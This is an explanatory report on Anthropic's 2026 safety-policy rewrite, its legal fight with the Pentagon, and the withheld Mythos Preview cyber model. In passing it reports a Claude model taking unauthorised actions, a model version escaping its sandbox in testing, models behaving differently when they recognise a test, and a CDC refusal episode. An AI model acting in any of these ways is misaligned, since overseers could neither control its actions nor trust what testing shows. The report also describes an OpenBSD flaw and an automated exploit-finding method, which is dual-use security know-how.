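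If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to meet or exceed that standard, but does not promise to delay in the meantime.

Anthropic promises to meet or exceed competitors' safety efforts, as TIME reported, so The Next Web was wrong to write that the new policy "commits only to matching competitors' safety efforts, not exceeding them". The policy also includes ASL-3 protections and Risk Reports that don't depend on competitors, and it would oblige Anthropic to do more than anyone else if it had a clear lead. The Next Web's summary also overstates the pledge to match competitors. Anthropic has not promised to match every competitor's safety efforts in all circumstances, and it will delay a model to do so only when all the relevant competitors are already careful.

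### The argument over the change

In the policy document, Anthropic expanded on Kaplan's point to TIME about competitors. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

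Karnofsky gave another reason, which depends less on what competitors do. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive security work or a long halt, so its staff had a strong incentive to find that no model had crossed one. Karnofsky also argued that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security, enough to stop the best-resourced states. Such a goal gives engineers little help in deciding what to do next, whereas an achievable one can get several departments working on the same problem.

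GovAI's first reaction to the rewrite was negative, but it ended up mildly in favour. It thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. It still had reservations. The old pledge had at least made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a report admitting high risk will not cause the same alarm as a halt. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and they might now weaken theirs without adding the new reports. Anthropic would also still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

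GovAI also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic did so in June, when it asked for the government to have the power to block releases, but in the autumn it circulated the much weaker draft bill. On 30 November Amodei returned to a stronger proposal, which would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is close to what Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do voluntarily.

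A standard based on competitors is also weak because they may all be inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises some of the company's choices but argues that it can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed now. Anthropic accepts this logic, since its industry-wide recommendations describe an absolute level of safety, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

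### When stopping alone reduces risk

The collective-action argument is weaker than it sounds, because a careful developer can reduce the risk by stopping even if less careful companies carry on. Suppose three developers each have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe: 2% for the careful one and 5% for each of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 11.6%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 9.8%.

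It stops helping if the others become more dangerous as a result. In this invented example, the benefit would disappear if the risk from each of them rose from 5% to about 6%. So Anthropic needs to show that its place at the frontier makes its competitors safer, or that its absence would make them more dangerous. That is plausible, because customers might move to a company with weaker safeguards, and lawmakers might listen less to a company that no longer builds the best models.

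In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes how he thinks the company improves its competitors. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The eleven frameworks that followed Anthropic's are firmer evidence of influence than this anecdote. But that influence makes the February rewrite more harmful, because companies that copied Anthropic's promise can also follow it in retreating. Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which has to count against any good the company does by being ahead.

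How much a pause achieves also depends on who is pausing and what they stop. A leader that holds back a model nobody else can match keeps that capability out of public hands for as long as its lead lasts. A mid-ranked company achieves much less, since customers can buy something similar elsewhere. Withholding a model from customers does little to prevent it from sabotaging its developer's research or to prevent a thief from stealing its weights, but halting its training may do a lot. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning well, but it would have to be very sure of the lead.

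A halt might also serve as a warning to governments, by showing that a company takes the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. GovAI thought the old commitment could have had this effect. But a company may become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can show others that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Governments might well ignore a halt made without such evidence, and investors might move their money to a competitor. A warning is more credible from a company that is ahead, since one that is behind has an obvious motive for asking everybody to stop.

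Anthropic has since paused twice, though no promise required it to. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's latest model. According to Ortutay, he said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

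*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. This counts against the idea that any pause by one company is ruinous, though one day's share price is a poor measure of what competitors gain in six weeks. A pause of a few weeks also sets a company back much less than the years that security against the most capable states might take.

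These pauses support Karnofsky's argument by showing that Anthropic can still stop after dropping its commitment to do so. But they don't replace the commitment, because outsiders could not have predicted either pause from the policy and have no agreed test for when the next one should begin or end. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

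### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of the changes.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic may pause even when the appendix on competitors does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
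| 3.3 | 26 May | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Another revision of the research threshold; at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance, receive fully unredacted Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause, which it was already free to do. Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, but this is only an intention, and the decision remains with the company. Version 3.2 did more for accountability because management could no longer pick the company's reviewers without the Trust's agreement.

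Most of the effort went into defining the research threshold. Version 3.1 specified that AI capabilities as a whole must improve at double the normal rate, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Version 3.4 excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach than some readers of the February text would have assumed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

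By the summer, it was hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, read the public findings as showing that Anthropic was already past it.

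On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. The safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, stated that this model alone had not met the threshold. The policy allows a decision based on expectations, for good reason. Zinner notes that a week earlier Anthropic had told investors that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

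Within nine months of removing the heaviest consequences for crossing the line, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, even though two revisions had made the line harder to cross. This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's claim about incentives. The declaration also did not force a halt, which is what GovAI had worried about. Amodei announced a voluntary delay twenty days later, and whether the appendix now obliges Anthropic to do more depends on what the company knows about its competitors' models.

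### Whether the old policy would have stopped the Mythos models

The old policy would probably not have stopped Anthropic from training Mythos Preview or releasing Fable 5, because cyberattacks were never one of its formal thresholds. GovAI notes that Anthropic had only placed them under "active assessment", which version 3.0 dropped. Anthropic went beyond what either policy required when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later cited this decision in defence of the company's record and counted the delay as four months.

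Automated research is a less clear case. Mythos Preview might have crossed the lower threshold that the February rewrite removed, which would have required Anthropic to set out a written case about misalignment. The higher threshold would have called for security against states. It corresponds to the one that METR thought Anthropic might have passed by 15 July, five weeks after Mythos 5 came out. The old policy might have delayed whatever Anthropic trained next, unless the company had used its escape clause.

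The old rules were most likely to matter for biological weapons. Since March 2025 they had included a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and a model that crossed it would have needed protections that Anthropic did not have. Version 3.3 redefined the corresponding threshold two weeks before the release of Mythos 5. A model now had to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give an expert team significant help. Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, so the new threshold is not higher in every respect. If Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold, it would have had to halt or invoke the escape clause.

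None of this would have addressed the cyber capabilities that alarmed officials in June, because neither policy sets a level of cyber capability at which Anthropic has to stop.

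## The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same weeks that Anthropic loosened its safety policy, it refused to drop two restrictions on the US military's use of Claude. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets with no person involved. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on whether that declaration was lawful.

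### The contract and the ultimatum

Until then Anthropic had been a keen military supplier. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The rest of the history, most of it undisputed, is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Their terms had always included the two restrictions, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and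 had no technical means of enforcing them.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging drafts by email, and Lin describes their tone as respectful throughout.

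On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its rewritten safety policy, Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic's head of policy said, and the government did not dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Hegseth also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it, and Amodei called them "inherently contradictory", Fortune (2026) reported.

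The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 February, Amodei announced that the company could not in good conscience agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. Agencies began to comply that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, State Department staff were told to cancel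 everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

### What the designation does in law

The formal designation came on 3 March under two statutes. Both allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that might sabotage sensitive technology, but they define the risk differently, and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
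|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

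Congress passed the older law because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to counterfeit parts and malicious code. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls its use against Anthropic unprecedented.

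Before the government bars an ordinary contractor, it normally has to tell the company why and hear its response. The older law doesn't require this, presumably, Lin reasoned, because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no constitutional right to that process. Instead, the Secretary must decide that no milder measure would work and explain to Congress which ones he considered. Anthropic is an American company that does a lot of business with the federal government, so it lost a protection that most targets of the law never had.

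The designation is also much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excludes a company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through a contractor. It does not bind other agencies, and a company that makes boots for the Army can still use Claude to write its marketing. Hegseth had announced a wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, effective immediately, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how it affected them. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban.

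Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the posts announcing its decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

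### Who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable

The Pentagon has a good argument about accountability. Officials and commanders answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the country fights, and the head of a software company does not. If one supplier can forbid a lawful operation, others can too, and commanders would have to plan around each company's objections. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military would understandably not want to call a vendor for permission during an attack.

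The Pentagon also had reason to care whether Claude would follow instructions. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests bad faith, but a refusal in combat would be dangerous whatever its cause. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over that system's lawful uses.

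Anthropic argues that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from what the company had learned about its models' failures in testing, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. A mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill people before anyone notices it. Aircraft makers also set limits on how their planes may be flown, and air forces do not usually see this as an attempt to take command. But an air force can exceed those limits at its own risk if it thinks the mission is worth it, and the Pentagon wanted the same freedom with Claude. Models are also improving quickly, so the reliability argument will eventually stop applying, and someone will have to decide when they are ready.

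The argument about surveillance would become stronger as models improve, and does not depend on Claude's failings. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, government agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers. When analysts had to read such records themselves, the work involved kept most people from being scrutinised. An AI system could combine the records into profiles of everyone in a city, possibly without breaking any law. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court on this point. Their *Unopposed Motion* (2026) accompanied a brief on how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to it.

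Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the two restrictions would have barely limited what the Pentagon planned to do. But "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" have no agreed definitions, and Fortune suggested that the dispute might be about how each side understood them. Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law allows, which Parnell's reply did not address. Anthropic's terms would also have let it accuse the Pentagon of breaking its contract over an operation that government lawyers had approved.

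The Pentagon's argument justifies refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for the designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not trying to hold the military to the deal. The government told Lin that cancelling its own contracts would not be enough, because other contractors might still build Claude into the systems they sold to the Pentagon. Cancelling the contracts would leave that gap, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

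### What rival developers accepted

At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By then the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google, Common Dreams reported, citing The New York Times. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" wording in every new AI contract, so Anthropic's rivals presumably had to accept it, whatever other protections they negotiated. The Pentagon and OpenAI said their contract included a "safety layer". In a message to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater" and described much of what they had said about it as "straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. The Civil Rights Litigation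 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic in the case from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 11 September, after the deadline had passed, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete.

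Anthropic's refusal therefore did not stop the Pentagon from getting frontier models on the terms it wanted. The company had predicted this result of unilateral restraint in its new safety policy. In the same week, it applied that reasoning to pausing development and ignored it when dealing with the Pentagon. The two positions are compatible if some uses are wrong even when another company would supply them, and Amodei's appeal to conscience suggests that he saw these two uses that way. But the refusal makes it harder to accept that competition leaves Anthropic no choice, since the company accepted a heavy commercial loss to keep a promise that its competitors had not made. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

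### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Its San Francisco lawsuit challenged Trump's instruction to the agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older statute. Lin blocked all three on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

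By the time she gave her final ruling on 27 August, the government had dropped the central claim in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic had shown that it could not change or shut down a model running on military systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, which it said might secretly train a future version of Claude to misbehave.

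Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, while praising Claude and clearing it for sensitive work. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press, and the government punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public statement. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had been retaliating for speech. Lin disagreed, concluding from the emails of early March that officials meant to make an example of Anthropic and would then have been willing to sign a deal quietly.

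Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, and that the designation broke the statute it relied on. Congress had written the older law to address covert sabotage, but Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, had written it himself. Lin rejected one significant claim by Anthropic, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering the agencies to stop using Claude.

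Lin's findings partly support Stan's conclusion in The Next Web that caution made Anthropic a target. But her account suggests that the caution alone would have been tolerated, and that Anthropic got into trouble by defending it in public. The government's official record for the case includes Amodei's January essay.

### The ruling in Washington

The challenge in the D.C. Circuit concerned only the 2018 law. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and the military had confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict, Fox News reported.

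At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might be unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and described Hegseth's decision as "a spectacular overreach". In June Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to reverse the designation.

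The judges split the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

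Katsas's ruling conflicts with Lin's partly because the statutes differ. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But Katsas also held that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, while Lin had found two constitutional violations in much the same events. The judges disagree about how much evidence the Pentagon needs before it can act on a fear of what a supplier might do.

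Katsas's argument is stronger than Anthropic would like, partly because of Anthropic's own research. Lin was reassured that the military tests each new model before using it, but Amodei had warned in January that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. If Anthropic cannot be sure of finding bad behaviour that it never intended, the Pentagon can hardly be sure of finding behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. But this applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon was installing. Anthropic differed only in being judged less trustworthy, and the evidence for that was mainly its public arguments and its refusal to sign. The "very close" email is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

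Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

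The full court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the direct conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one.

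Anthropic entered December with a partial victory. Lin's ruling protects its business with civilian agencies and with contractors for work outside the Pentagon, though no agency has to buy from it. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The D.C. Circuit panel delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but this helped Anthropic little because the court had never suspended the designation.

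### The agencies that wanted Mythos

The designation became awkward for the government in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and several agencies wanted to use it. Lin cites news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. He also cites reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects classified government networks, had begun to deploy it. Amodei's talks at the White House that month were part of a broader improvement in relations between Anthropic and the government.

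The two court cases affected these agencies differently. NASA is a civilian agency, so Lin's injunction had lifted the order for it to drop Anthropic's products. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, and parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos.

Lin saw the government's interest in the model as further evidence that the designation was a pretext, because officials who really expected sabotage from Anthropic would not have wanted its most powerful model for sensitive work. The Pentagon could answer that using Mythos to look for software flaws is less dangerous than relying on Claude in a weapons system, where a hidden fault could kill people. That would be a reason to restrict particular uses of Anthropic's models, a milder measure than excluding the company.

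## Mythos Preview, withheld from the public and shared with chosen partners

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans for a general release. Like other Claude models, Mythos Preview was general-purpose, but it was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software. Anthropic wanted its Project Glasswing partners to use it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. By early June, the company and the White House disagreed about who else should have access to Mythos Preview.

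### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, steal data or take control of the machine. An exploit is a working attack on such a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

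*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for security flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code for likely mistakes, ran the program to check them and, if it found a flaw, wrote a report with a demonstration of the attack. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files Claude had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out the trivial findings.

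The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When an OpenBSD machine sends data over a network, it keeps a list of the ranges that the recipient has not yet confirmed. The recipient reports each range it has received, and OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could claim a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the machine then treated one number as lying both before and after the same data. It deleted the only entry on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

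Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 never managed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

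The model gained these skills through general improvements in coding and reasoning, without Anthropic training it specifically for them. This suggests that other companies' models will gain the same skills as they get better at programming.

Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also disclosed that during internal testing, a version of the model had escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment.

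Outsiders could check little of this in April. Developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some findings, which would let it prove later what it had known at the time.

The best independent evidence from that month is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation,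 which involved industrial control systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model finished the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts in May, and the corporate attack in 6 of 10.

These simulations were easier than real attacks because nobody was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

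### A head start for defenders

Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people feared when they first appeared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect AI to favour defenders eventually too, because developers will be able to check code before they ship it. The years before that are dangerous because the world still runs on old code full of flaws that a model can find cheaply. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some of those flaws before attackers can use it to look for them.

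How long the head start lasts depends on Anthropic's competitors. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's figures also suggest that the head start will be short. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

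Defenders also have to use the time well. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The launch list had twelve names: Anthropic; the big cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google; the hardware companies NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organisations received access at the same time or soon after.

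By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the company's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

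Anthropic published a breakdown of how many findings from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had been checked, but it did not publish one for its partners' findings.

| Open-source vulnerabilities, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
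| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, partly on Claude's own rating | 530 |
| Of the 530, patched | 75 |

About 9% of the flaws that people checked were false alarms, which is a low rate for this kind of work. But more than a third of the checked flaws were either less serious than the model had estimated or not real. If the partners' total includes many ratings that nobody has checked, the number of serious flaws could be well below 10,000, though it would still be very large.

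The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem for Anthropic's plan. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked the company to send its reports more slowly. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 97 fixed. Anthropic had already answered this kind of criticism in May, saying that most reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches, and that many more were on the way. It also conceded that the model was adding work to an overloaded system.

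A patch does not end the danger either, because users have to install it and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits from flaws that were publicly known but not yet widely patched. A head start is therefore most useful to an organisation like Mozilla, which has engineers to write fixes and can send updates directly to its users, and much less useful to a volunteer project whose code is used in thousands of other products.

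### Whether the danger was marketing

A model considered too dangerous to sell is a striking advertisement for the company that made it. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the commentator Wiblin for treating the decision to withhold Mythos as a costly sacrifice. Wiblin had argued that the model would probably push Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay suggests that, before its share listing, Anthropic may have been building excitement for a model that was not ready.

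Partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and the AI Security Institute tested it soon afterwards, so there is little reason to think it wasn't ready. A better question is whether Anthropic exaggerated its abilities. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the June order. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The uncertainty range was 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

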